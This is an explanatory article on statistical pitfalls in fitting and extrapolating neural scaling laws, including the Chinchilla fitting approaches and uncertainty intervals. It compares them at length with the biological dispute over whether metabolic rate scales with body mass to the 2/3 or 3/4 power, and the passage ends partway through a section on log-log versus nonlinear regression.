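# Statistical pitfalls in fitting and extrapolating neural scaling laws

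## What a scaling law is and how one is fitted

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the amount of training data, and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers train a set of small models of increasing size, called a scaling ladder, with the same recipe and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to predict the performance of a larger model that they can usually afford to train only once.

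Most of this work concerns language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Researchers usually measure how well a model does this by its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a loss of 2 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token.

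### Power laws and straight lines

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 of them quantified the trend with a power law. A power law is a relation of the form

y = A·x^b

where A is a constant and b is the exponent. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^b, whatever value x had to begin with. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log A + b·log x

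which is the equation of a straight line with slope b. On a graph with logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal factors, a power law is therefore straight, and one can estimate its exponent by log-log regression, that is, by fitting a line to the logarithms. An added constant spoils this. If y = E + A·x^b with b negative, the curve bends and levels off at E, and only the excess y − E follows a straight line.

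For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters. When data were plentiful, the loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the result's influence to its range, since a trend that holds over many orders of magnitude lets researchers use small models to predict the performance of a large one.

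### The two standard formulas

A run can fall short because the model is too small or because it saw too little text, so a useful formula needs both N and the number of training tokens, D. Kaplan and colleagues proposed

L(N, D) = [ (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D ]^(α_D)

Here L is the loss. N excludes the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, because the trend was cleaner without them. The exponents α_N and α_D give the rate of improvement when only parameters or only data, respectively, are scarce. As D grows without limit, D_c/D vanishes and the loss becomes (N_c/N)^(α_N). With unlimited N, the loss becomes (D_c/D)^(α_D). The constants N_c and D_c set the scale and have no deeper meaning, since their values depend on how the text is split into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues estimated α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³.

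Under their formula, the loss would go to zero with enough parameters and data. They knew this could not hold forever, because natural language is partly unpredictable, but they did not see the loss level off in the range they studied.

The formula now in widest use has a floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind, and it goes by the name of the model they then built, Chinchilla:

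L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would incur; in principle it equals the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the added loss from using a finite model, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^β is the added loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces this form to work by Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2020.

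Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Others later corrected these values, but they are good enough to show the arithmetic. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.08 and the data penalty is 0.16, so the formula gives a loss of 1.94. For a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.25, and the loss is 1.99. The formula gives the larger model a higher loss because training on fewer tokens raises the loss more than the extra parameters lower it.

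The two formulas also differ in how they combine N and D. In the Chinchilla form the penalties add, so the gain from a bigger model is the same however much text it is trained on. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) contrasts this with the Kaplan form, where an outer exponent makes the gain from increasing either N or D depend on the amount of the other.

### Splitting a compute budget

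Training compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), links the two quantities. For each token, a transformer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6ND

Hoffmann and colleagues compared this shortcut with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within about 10%.

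With C fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal allocation is the split that gives the lowest loss, and it follows from the Chinchilla formula in a few lines. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N rises, the size penalty falls and the data penalty grows. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives the balance point:

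α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Replacing D by C/(6N) once more and solving for N yields

N_opt = G·(C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^b

with a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponents a and b add up to 1 because N times D is proportional to C. Since β is in the numerator of a, a smaller β makes a smaller. The data penalty then shrinks more slowly, so more of each extra unit of compute has to go into data. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, a is 0.45 and b is 0.55, so ten times the compute calls for a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as many tokens. If α and β are equal, N and D grow by the same factor and the number of tokens per parameter, D/N, stays constant.

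Lourie and colleagues note that along this optimal path, the excess loss L − E is a power law in compute, with exponent −αβ/(α+β). For the values above, the exponent is about −0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the excess loss by about 30%.

### Three ways to fit the law

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a and b in three ways, and later authors still refer to these by number.

Approach 1 fixes the model sizes and varies the number of tokens. The team trained models from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, each size four times, with training lengths that spanned a factor of 16. In each run the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, fell tenfold over the planned length. The team smoothed and interpolated the loss curves to get each run's loss at every level of compute it had passed through. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, evenly spaced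 on a logarithmic scale, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its N and D. Power laws fitted to these points, N against C and D against C, gave a = 0.50 and b = 0.50.

Approach 2 fixes the compute instead. The team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and, within each, trained models of many sizes, with the number of tokens following from the size and the budget. Only the final loss of each run counts. Plotted against the logarithm of N, the losses for one budget form a valley, the IsoFLOP curve: models on the left are too small, and models on the right have read too little. One then fits a parabola to each valley,

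L = p·(log N)² + q·log N + r

and takes its lowest point, at log N = −q/(2p), as the best size for that budget. A straight line through the nine minima, log N against log C, has slope a. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained 0.49. The parabola is an approximation that is good close to the bottom of the valley, where almost any smooth curve looks like one. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, describe the method as arguably the most widely adopted of the three, with users at Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon. Its attraction is that it needs nothing harder than fitting parabolas and lines.

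Approach 3 estimates E, A, B, α and β all at once, from the final losses of the runs in the other two approaches. It looks for the values that minimize

the sum over all runs of Huber_δ( log L_predicted − log L_observed )

Fitting the logarithm of the loss makes errors proportional, so a 1% miss counts the same at a high loss as at a low one. The Huber function squares small errors but grows linearly once an error exceeds a threshold δ, which keeps a few bad runs from dominating the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, so any run off by more than about 0.1% falls in the linear part. They found that with larger thresholds, the fit followed the low-compute runs too closely and predicted the high-compute ones badly.

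No simple equation gives the minimum, so it has to be found by numerical search. The team used L-BFGS, an algorithm that reduces the objective step by step and estimates its curvature from recent steps. They searched over the logarithms of A, B and E, which keeps all three positive. Such a search can get stuck in a local minimum, so the team started it from every point of a grid with five values each for α, β and log E and six each for log A and log B (4,500 starting points in all), and kept the best result. The formulas for a and b then gave allocation exponents of 0.46 and 0.54. Kaplan and colleagues had put a at 0.73, a disagreement that later work traced to details of training and counting.

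The approaches also differ in what they estimate. Li and colleagues distinguish "ratio optimization", which returns only the best split between N and D, from "performance prediction", which returns a loss. Approaches 1 and 2 are ratio optimization, so getting a loss from them requires fitting another curve. *Using Transformers to Generate 3-Manifold Triangulations* (2026), which applies language-model methods to a problem in topology, fits parabolas to get a = 0.49, then separately fits loss against compute to get an irreducible loss of 0.79 and an exponent of 0.15 for the excess loss. As a check, it also uses Approach 3, which gives 0.50, 0.81 and 0.15 for the same three quantities in a single fit.

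### What the forecasts are for

The Chinchilla study originally set out to choose a model size. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. Hoffmann and colleagues asked what size would have been best for that budget, got answers between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and built Chinchilla with 70 billion, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The budget was about 190 times the largest one on their IsoFLOP curves. This ratio of the target scale to the largest fitted scale is the extrapolation factor. Developers sometimes prefer a model smaller than the optimum because it is cheaper to run after training. According to Czech and colleagues, teams building small and medium-sized models usually choose to train them on more data than the optimum calls for. Planning such a model requires the full formula for L(N, D), because the target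 lies off the optimal path.

Researchers also use scaling laws to compare designs. Two architectures may perform alike at ten million parameters but improve at different rates as they grow. The one with the steeper line will perform better at a large enough scale, even if it does worse at every model size tested. Lourie and colleagues, for example, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters to study where in a transformer to put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a workable range.

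Scaling laws are also used to predict the loss of the costly run. Videau and colleagues report that frontier laboratories rely almost exclusively on a simple method, in which they hold tokens per parameter fixed, fit loss against compute alone, and extend the curve. Academic groups do the same on a smaller scale. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes a formula fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and then applied to models of up to 600 million, an extrapolation factor of 20 in model size. Li and colleagues also list debugging as a use, because a large run that leaves its expected curve early may have a fault.

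### Residuals, errors and intervals

These forecasts all depend on numbers estimated from a limited set of runs, and statistics has standard terms for the resulting uncertainty.

A residual is the observed value minus the value on the fitted curve. If a model finishes with a loss of 2.53 where the curve gives 2.50, the residual is 0.03. In a fit to logarithms, as in Approach 3, the residual is the difference between the two logarithms. Here that is 0.012, or an error of about 1.2%.

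The standard error of an estimate is how much it would typically vary if someone repeated the whole experiment with fresh runs of the same kind. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the Chinchilla formula to 240 runs they had reconstructed from a published graph, and estimated a at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

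A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If the estimates are normally distributed, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors either side of the estimate, and a 95% interval extends 1.96. For the exponent just quoted, these intervals run from 0.49 to 0.54 and from 0.48 to 0.55. The percentage is the share of intervals built this way that would contain the true value if the experiment were repeated many times. One can also compute a confidence interval for the fitted curve at any chosen scale.

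A prediction interval is a range for the result of one new run, and it is wider than the confidence interval for the curve. Even someone who knew the true curve could not predict a single run's loss exactly, because training starts from random numbers. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation in loss between random seeds (different random starts) at roughly 0.02. Suppose that this is a standard deviation, and that the height of the curve at the target scale has a standard error of 0.01. The two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.022. The 95% confidence interval for the curve is then plus or minus 0.02, and the 95% prediction interval for the run is plus or minus 0.044. More small runs would narrow the confidence interval towards zero, but could never bring the prediction interval below about plus or minus 0.04.

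The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the fitted parameters without a formula for the standard error. One draws runs at random from the data, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. One then refits the law to the new set and repeats the procedure many times. Besiroglu and colleagues used 4,000 repetitions, and *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) reports 1,500. The standard deviation of the refitted values serves as the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% serves as a confidence interval. A variant, the wild bootstrap, keeps every run in place and randomly flips the signs of the residuals before each refit; *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) uses it for curves of the form E + B·x^(−β). Because each refit produces a complete set of parameters, the bootstrap also shows which parameters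 vary together, such as whether a higher E tends to come with a steeper exponent.

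## Metabolic rate and body size: a long dispute over one exponent

Biologists were fitting straight lines on logarithmic axes long before anyone trained a neural network. Their best-known case relates an animal's basal metabolic rate, the energy it uses while resting, fasting and neither cold nor hot, to its body mass:

R = c·M^b

Here R is the metabolic rate, M is the mass, c is a constant and b is the exponent. Allometry is the study of how traits such as metabolic rate change with body size. For most of a century, researchers in the field have disagreed about whether b is 2/3, 3/4 or not a fixed number.

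### From 2/3 to 3/4

The case for 2/3 comes from geometry. If an animal doubles in length, width and height, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so surface area is proportional to M^(2/3) as long as shape and density stay the same. A warm-blooded animal loses heat mainly through its surface and must produce as much heat as it loses to keep a steady temperature.

Hulbert (2014), in *A sceptics view*, traces this "surface law" to Sarrus and Rameaux in 1838 and describes an early test by the nutritionist Max Rubner, who in 1883 measured the energy use of seven dogs weighing between 3 and 31 kg. The smallest dog used about 2.5 times as much energy per kilogram as the largest, but all seven used between 1,036 and 1,212 kcal a day per square metre of skin. These were not basal rates, since the dogs had eaten and the room was at about 15 °C. Surface area also need not scale as the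 2/3 power of body mass, because large and small species differ in shape. Measured exponents for the surface area of mammals and birds fall between 0.65 and 0.73.

According to *In the Beat of a Heart* (2006), a popular history, Rubner first thought that temperature sensors in the skin set the metabolic rate, but he later gave up the idea. Other physiologists found that changing an animal's insulation did not change its basal metabolic rate.

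In *Body Size and Metabolism*, Kleiber (1932) tested the surface law more widely, using averages for 13 groups of animals, from ring doves of 0.15 kg to steers of 679 kg. Under the surface law, heat production per square metre should be about the same at every size, but the six heaviest groups averaged 1,182 kcal per square metre a day and the six lightest 670. Kleiber then divided each group's heat production by its body weight raised to various powers and found that a power of 0.74 left the least trend with size. At that power, the 13 results had a standard deviation of 7.6% of their mean, compared with 23.9% at 2/3.

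The neighbouring values did almost as well, with 7.9% at 0.73 and 8.1% at 0.75. Leaving out the four groups of ruminants moved the best power to 0.73. Kleiber wrote that the material was "not adequate enough to decide conclusively" which power between 2/3 and 3/4 was right.

Samuel Brody, another agricultural scientist, reported 0.73 in the same year, using much of the same data. According to Hulbert, Brody rounded down to 0.7 and Kleiber rounded up to 3/4, partly because a 3/4 power is easy to calculate on a slide rule by cubing the mass and then taking the square root twice. European animal scientists adopted the 3/4 power as their standard in 1965.

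Later confirmations were less independent than they looked. In *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, Dodds, Rothman and Weitz (2001) checked the most cited data sets. Brody's 1945 list had 67 mammals, but 32 of the entries were artificial. Brody had calculated most of these from earlier equations and corrected a few for the animals' activity. Hemmingsen's 1960 study, often cited as proof that the law is universal, had 15 mammals, mostly taken from Brody. Hemmingsen drew a line with slope 0.73 for them because Kleiber and Brody had established that value, and did not compute a best fit.

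### How much a twelfth matters

The two candidate exponents, 2/3 and 3/4, differ by 1/12. The largest mammals are roughly a million times heavier than the smallest (2.4 grams to 3.8 tonnes in one compilation). With an exponent of 2/3, an animal a million times heavier than another uses 10⁴, or 10,000, times as much energy. With 3/4, it uses 10^4.5, or about 31,600, times as much. Two lines with these exponents that agree at one end of the range therefore differ by a factor of 10^(6/12), about 3.2, at the other. Fitted lines would lie closer together because they would cross within the range. If they cross in the middle, they differ by a factor of about 1.8 at either end.

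Individual species deviate from the trend by about as much. Among mammals up to 10 kg, Dodds and colleagues found that the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.153 in base-10 logarithms, or a factor of 1.4. About one species in twenty therefore lies more than a factor of two from the line. On a graph, both candidate lines stay within the cloud of points along its whole length.

Scatter averages out, though, with enough species and a wide enough range of body mass. The standard error of a fitted slope is roughly the standard deviation of the residuals, divided by the standard deviation of log M and by the square root of the number of species. With the scatter just quoted, 20 species spaced evenly over six orders of magnitude would give a standard error of 0.02, a quarter of the gap between 2/3 and 3/4. Within a single order of magnitude, the same precision would take about 700 species.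 Modern compilations have hundreds of species and a very wide range of masses, so scatter alone cannot explain why the dispute continued. But the calculation assumes that the species are independent and that the relation is a power law, and both assumptions turned out to be doubtful.

### A theory for 3/4

For decades, the 3/4 exponent had no generally accepted explanation. In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed one based on the network of vessels that carries blood from the heart to the tissues. According to Dodds and colleagues, the theory makes four basic assumptions: evolution has minimized the rate at which warm-blooded animals dissipate energy; the dissipation that matters occurs in transport through the supply network; the network reaches every part of the body; and the capillaries, its smallest vessels, are the same size in every species.

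From these, West, Brown and Enquist concluded that the network branches by the same rule at every level. If each vessel splits into n smaller ones, each smaller vessel is n^(−1/3) times as long as its parent and n^(−1/2) times as wide. The length ratio is required to fill a three-dimensional body, and the width ratio keeps the total cross-sectional area the same at every level.

The exponent then follows from counting. Suppose n is 8, so that vessels halve in length at each branching, and build a larger animal by joining eight copies of an existing network to a new main vessel. The new animal has eight times as many capillaries. Its total cross-section is eight times as large at every level, and its longest vessel is twice as long as before. Since the volume of blood in a level is cross-section times length, and the largest vessels hold most of the blood, the total volume rises by a factor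 of about 8 × 2 = 16. In general, with N_c standing for the number of capillaries,

blood volume ∝ N_c · N_c^(1/3) = N_c^(4/3)

The argument also assumes that blood volume is proportional to body mass, which measurements support. N_c is then proportional to M^(3/4). The last premise is that metabolic rate R is proportional to the number of capillaries. R is then also proportional to M^(3/4), so an animal 16 times as heavy would use eight times as much energy.

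Dodds and colleagues checked the derivation and concluded that 3/4 does not follow from the stated assumptions. Minimizing dissipation does not force the branching ratios to be the same at every level. With smooth flow, as in narrow pipes, the calculation gives an exponent of about 1. With pulsing flow, which was supposed to give 3/4, the equations are inconsistent and imply blood vessels with walls of negative thickness. Reasonable corrections give 6/7. One can still get 3/4 by assuming the branching ratios, but then the result no longer comes from minimizing dissipation. The link between capillaries and resting metabolism is also uncertain, since a resting animal does not use all its capillaries at once. Hulbert adds that blood returning from resting tissue still carries plenty of oxygen, which is hard to reconcile with a metabolic rate limited by supply.

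Competitors of the network theory derived the same exponent in other ways. Agutter and Wheatley's (2004) review, *Metabolic scaling*, describes how McMahon derived 3/4 from the stiffness of bones. If a bone must not buckle, the cube of its length grows as the square of its diameter. Mass grows as length times diameter squared, so the cross-section of a limb, and with it the power of its muscles, is proportional to M^(3/4). Economos combined surface area with work against gravity and also got an exponent near 3/4. Others have treated metabolism as exchange across the surface of a four-dimensional body.

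These explanations start from different physics, and at most a few of them can be the real cause. People who already know the answer is 3/4 can evidently derive it without much difficulty, so a successful derivation is weak evidence for the exponent. Agutter and Wheatley are just as wary of 2/3, which Dodds and colleagues had used as a null hypothesis, the default that data must overturn. Heat loss through the skin is no reason to expect 2/3 in cold-blooded animals or microbes, and it may not be the main use of energy even in a resting mammal.

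### The re-analyses

The most informative result in the re-analysis by Dodds and colleagues came from fitting the exponent repeatedly to Heusner's 1991 compilation of 391 mammal species, each time including heavier animals.

| Heaviest mass included | Species | Fitted exponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 276 | 0.662 | 0.620 to 0.704 |
| 10 kg | 357 | 0.668 | 0.643 to 0.693 |
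| 100 kg | 381 | 0.698 | 0.675 to 0.720 |
| 3,670 kg | 391 | 0.710 | 0.689 to 0.731 |

For species up to 10 kg, the estimated exponent is 0.668, very close to 2/3. Adding the 34 heavier species, fewer than a tenth of the total, raises it to 0.710, and the confidence interval for the full set excludes 2/3, 3/4 and the earlier estimate of 0.668. A confidence interval covers the true exponent at its stated rate only if there is one true exponent, but each of these intervals describes the average slope over a different range of mass.

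Other data sets had the same pattern. Bartels had reported an exponent of 0.66 for about 85 mammals, but 0.42 for those below 0.26 kg and 0.76 for the rest. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, found that the slope increases with mass in sets of 391 and 619 species. For 398 bird species, however, Dodds and colleagues obtained 0.664, which is compatible with 2/3 and clearly incompatible with 3/4.

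Parts of this re-analysis are weaker than the table. For the 34 heaviest mammals, Dodds and colleagues report a slope of 0.877 with a standard error of 0.088, and reject 3/4 with a p-value below 10⁻⁷. Those figures cannot all be right, because 0.877 is only 1.4 standard errors above 3/4. They also split Kleiber's 13 groups at 10 kg and found slopes of 0.667 below and 0.754 above. They call the groups mammals, but the five below 10 kg in Kleiber's table are hens, pigeons, ring doves, male rats and female rats. Four of these five weigh 0.3 kg or less, so the lower slope depends almost entirely on the hens. Kleiber thought the hens' low value might be due to their having sat in the dark during the measurements.

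Larger compilations of data did not bring agreement. For mammals, White and Seymour argued for 2/3 in 2003, Savage and colleagues responded by defending 3/4 in 2004, and three later teams concluded that neither value was appropriate (Kozłowski, Konarzewski and Czarnoleski, 2020, *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates*).

The defence raised a real statistical point about how to weight species. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, replots Savage and colleagues' data for 1,006 mammals and notes that about half of the species are rodents. Ordinary regression counts every species equally, so the many small species dominate the fit. Giving each order of magnitude of body size the same weight would make large mammals count for more, and would raise the exponent if they follow a steeper slope. Both choices are defensible, since weighting by species describes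 the typical species and weighting by size describes the trend across sizes. If the relation were an exact power law, the two exponents would agree apart from noise.

Altmann also cites a review of 24 data sets on birds and mammals in which the exponents range from 0.65 to 0.96. White, Cassey and Blackburn analysed 127 published exponents in 2007 and concluded that there was "no single true allometric exponent". Altmann thinks disputes like this one persist mainly because researchers differ in their methods of analysis, their models and how they interpret statistical laws, and less because of new observations.

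### Curvature

In 2010 Kolokotrones and colleagues proposed that the exponents 2/3 and 3/4 both approximate a curve. On logarithmic axes the mammal data bend upwards, so the exponent increases with body mass (summarized in Griebeler and Werner, 2016, *Mass, phylogeny, and temperature are sufficient to explain differences in metabolic scaling*). Kolokotrones's team used a compilation of 695 species and a similar, smaller one. They argued that the bend explained why earlier teams had disagreed and that the network theory needed modification.

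Their formula adds a squared term to the straight line:

log R = β₀ + β₁·log M + β₂·(log M)²

The slope at any given mass is then β₁ + 2β₂·log M. Ballesteros, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling*, fitted this formula to 637 mammals and compared it with a pure power law and with a formula of their own:

R = a·M + b·M^(2/3)

In their formula, the first term represents energy the animal puts to use and the second represents heat lost through its surface. The slope rises from 2/3 in very small animals towards 1 in very large ones. Their reported coefficients imply the following exponents.

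| Body mass | Exponent, quadratic formula | Exponent, two-term formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 100 g | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 1 kg | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 10 kg | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 100 kg | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 1 tonne | 0.93 | 0.89 |

A straight line fitted to such a curve has roughly the curve's slope at the middle of the data. If the quadratic formula were exactly right, evenly spaced species between 10 g and 1 kg would give an exponent of 0.67, those between 10 g and 100 kg would give 0.73, and those between 1 kg and 1 tonne would give 0.83. With enough species, each estimate could have a very narrow confidence interval, but more data from the same ranges would not bring the estimates closer together.

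Ballesteros and colleagues compared the three formulas using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. Lower scores are better. The pure power law scored −1,220, the two-term formula −1,264 and the quadratic −1,271. A gap of more than ten usually counts as strong evidence, so the pure power law is clearly the worst of the three, even though it accounts for about 95% of the variance in the data. The evidence for the quadratic over the two-term formula is weaker. The quadratic scores seven points better, but the two-term formula has one fewer parameter and a physical interpretation.

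The three formulas give similar predictions in the middle of the data but very different ones beyond it. For a 1 kg mammal, they predict 2.5 to 2.8 watts. For a mammal of 100 tonnes, about the size of a large whale, the power law predicts 11 kilowatts, the two-term formula 49 and the quadratic 75.

A serious objection to the curve is that related species resemble one another. Two species of mouse share most of their evolutionary history, so they are not two independent observations of how size affects metabolism. If the groups of large mammals have high metabolic rates because of diet or ancestry, the groups' separate straight lines can look like one curve. Heusner had made a related argument years earlier. According to Agutter and Wheatley, Heusner held that small and large mammals lie on parallel lines with slopes of about 0.67 but different heights, and that a single line fitted through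 both is steeper than either.

Griebeler and Werner tested for this with 519 species in 17 orders (groups such as rodents, bats and primates). For each order, and for mammals as a whole, they compared 16 models, which differed in whether they allowed curvature and whether they corrected for body temperature or shared ancestry. Straight lines did better than curves in every case except carnivores and pangolins. Most of the best models corrected for ancestry, and no single exponent fitted all the orders.

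This weakens the case for a universal curve, but the sample was not well suited to finding one. Griebeler and Werner had to leave out ten orders for lack of data on temperature or ancestry, including whales, elephants, and the group that contains horses and rhinoceroses. These orders include many of the largest mammals, and the bend is most visible at that end of the size range. Birds also give little support for a general curve. Ballesteros and colleagues found that their two-term formula scored no better than a power law for 510 flying species.

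### Counting the studies

Glazier (2022), in *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, tried to settle the dispute by counting publications. Glazier counted 358 studies published between 1900 and 2019 that documented significant variation in the exponent, and 22 that supported a universal value of 3/4. The count includes comparisons both within and between species, and covers both active and resting animals. The article lists the publications in a supplement, but its main text gives no search terms or rules for inclusion.

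The ratio of 16 to 1 is less decisive than it seems. The survey was by a long-standing critic of the 3/4 law. Also, a study of one fish species at two temperatures can show that the exponent varies, whereas supporting a universal law takes a broad comparison. Defenders of the 3/4 law had never denied that exponents vary, but they held that the variation was secondary or came from narrow ranges of mass and small samples.

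In Glazier's survey of 642 scaling relationships from 218 animal species, 50.2% of the exponents differed significantly from 3/4. The share was 72.7% among relationships that covered at least two orders of magnitude in mass, and 88.5% among those that covered at least 2.5. If 3/4 were the true value everywhere and only noise obscured it, a test at the 5% level would reject it about 5% of the time, however wide the range. We would expect the share to rise if the true exponents differ from 3/4, because wider ranges make the differences easier to detect. The rise does not show that the differences are large, because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. But the group averages also vary a good deal, from 0.67 for snails and their relatives to 0.83 for insects and 0.95 for open-water invertebrates.

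Studies reporting variation became less frequent in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the network theory was new and influential. Their number then rose, from 34 in the 1990s to 82 in the 2010s. Glazier infers that belief in the law had discouraged people from looking for exceptions, but admits that the evidence is circumstantial.

Later work has not settled the question. *A Nonlinear Dynamical View of Kleiber's Law*, by Camacho-Vidales and Robledo (2023), treats 3/4 as universal among plants and animals and offers a new explanation from statistical mechanics. *The Relevance of Time in Biological Scaling* (2023) instead treats variation in the exponent as proof that no such law exists. In a review, *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*, Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) write that both the physical basis of Kleiber's law and its statistical validity are still disputed,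 although the data now cover more than twenty orders of magnitude in mass.

*The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law* (2026) derives an exponent of 3/4 for large mammals and one of up to 0.88 for very small ones, with the change at about 8.7 grams. The compilations described above show the opposite pattern, with a shallower slope at the small end. The paper cites reports of exponents between 0.87 and 0.95 in small mammals as support. Heusner's data can hardly test the prediction, because they include only 17 species up to 10 grams, and the 95% interval for the slope among those runs from −0.8 to 1.7.

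### From animals to training runs

Researchers who fit scaling laws to neural networks face the same choices that divided the biologists, beginning with the range of scales to include. Even with many models, a range of only one order of magnitude can leave the exponent very uncertain, just as a narrow range of body mass does. The resulting forecast error grows with the extrapolation factor. For a forecast at 190 times the largest fitted scale, as in the Chinchilla study, an error of 1/12 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of 1.5.

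The exponent also depends on which data are included. Dropping four groups of ruminants changed Kleiber's exponent by 0.01, and adding 34 large species changed that of Dodds and colleagues by 0.04. Low-compute runs influenced some of the Chinchilla fits much as small mammals influenced the metabolic fits. One can check for this by refitting without the smallest runs, then without the largest, to see whether the exponent drifts. A steady drift suggests curvature, which can be present even when the fit explains a high share of the variance.

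Hemmingsen's line shows how expectations can bias a fit. Once a theory or a famous paper supports an exponent, people use that exponent to draw the line, choose the data or explain away exceptions, and the next reader counts the result as confirmation. The safeguard is to ask what exponent someone who had never heard of the old one would get from the new data.

The comparison with neural scaling has limits, however, because researchers have more control over training runs than biologists have over species. Biologists cannot set the masses of mammal species, or vary mass while holding diet, shape and ancestry fixed. A researcher with a scaling ladder can space the model sizes evenly, keep the recipe the same and repeat a run with a new random seed. Training runs are also much less noisy. Changing the seed shifts a language model's loss by around 1%, while mammals of the same mass commonly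 differ in metabolic rate by 40% or more. But if the larger models in a ladder also have different learning rates or see different data, the effect of size is confounded with the effects of those differences, much as it is in animals.

Biologists mostly argue about the range of body sizes that living animals already span, whereas developers want to extrapolate to a model larger than any in their data. Three formulas for mammalian metabolic rate agree at 1 kg but differ sevenfold at 100 tonnes, which shows how unreliable such extrapolation can be. Developers can at least train the larger model to find out which formula was right.

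## What a straight line on logarithmic axes can and cannot show

Most of the exponents in the metabolic dispute came from log-log regression, and researchers often examine neural scaling laws on logarithmic axes too. Log-log regression assumes a particular kind of noise. Even when that assumption holds, a good straight-line fit is weak evidence for a power law, and even weaker evidence that the trend continues beyond the data.

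### Two models of error

Measurements scatter around any curve, so a statistical model needs a term for the scatter. Log-log regression uses

log y = log A + b·log x + ε

where ε is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, usually taken to be normally distributed. With natural logarithms, undoing the transformation gives

y = A·x^b·e^ε

The error therefore multiplies the curve. If σ is 0.1, a typical observation lies about 10% above or below the curve, whether y is 1 or 1,000. The usual alternative is nonlinear regression on the original measurements, which normally adds the error instead:

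y = A·x^b + ε

A typical miss then has the same absolute size everywhere.

Fitting a curve by least squares on the logarithmic scale weights observations very differently from fitting it on the original scale. Suppose a curve is 10% too low for an animal that uses 1 watt and for another that uses 1,000 watts. On the logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally. On the original scale, they are 0.1 watts and 100 watts, and because least squares adds up squared errors, the second counts a million times as much.

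Gary Packard, a biologist at Colorado State University, has argued for years that allometry relies too much on logarithms. He says log transformation gives small values too much influence and hides outliers, and that the resulting equation can fail badly for the largest animals. Xiao, White and colleagues (2011) describe a prominent example in *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression*. Savage's team had obtained an exponent of 0.74 for mammals by log-log regression, but when Packard and Geoffrey Birchard refitted the data by nonlinear regression in 2008, they got 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.94).

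Most of that difference came from the elephant, which was almost ten times as heavy as the next heaviest animal in the data. When Packard and Birchard removed it as an outlier, the nonlinear estimate fell from 0.91 to 0.69, while the log-log estimate fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. An analysis in watts is therefore not automatically safer, because one very large observation can determine the exponent. But Packard and Birchard also found that the residuals from the log-log line formed a curve, with or without the elephant.

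### Testing the error model

Kerkhoff and Enquist (2009) defended the use of logarithms in *Multiplicative by nature*, arguing that variation in biology is generally proportional. A 10% difference between two mice is comparable to a 10% difference between two elephants, but a 50-watt difference in metabolic rate would be trivial for an elephant and impossible for a mouse.

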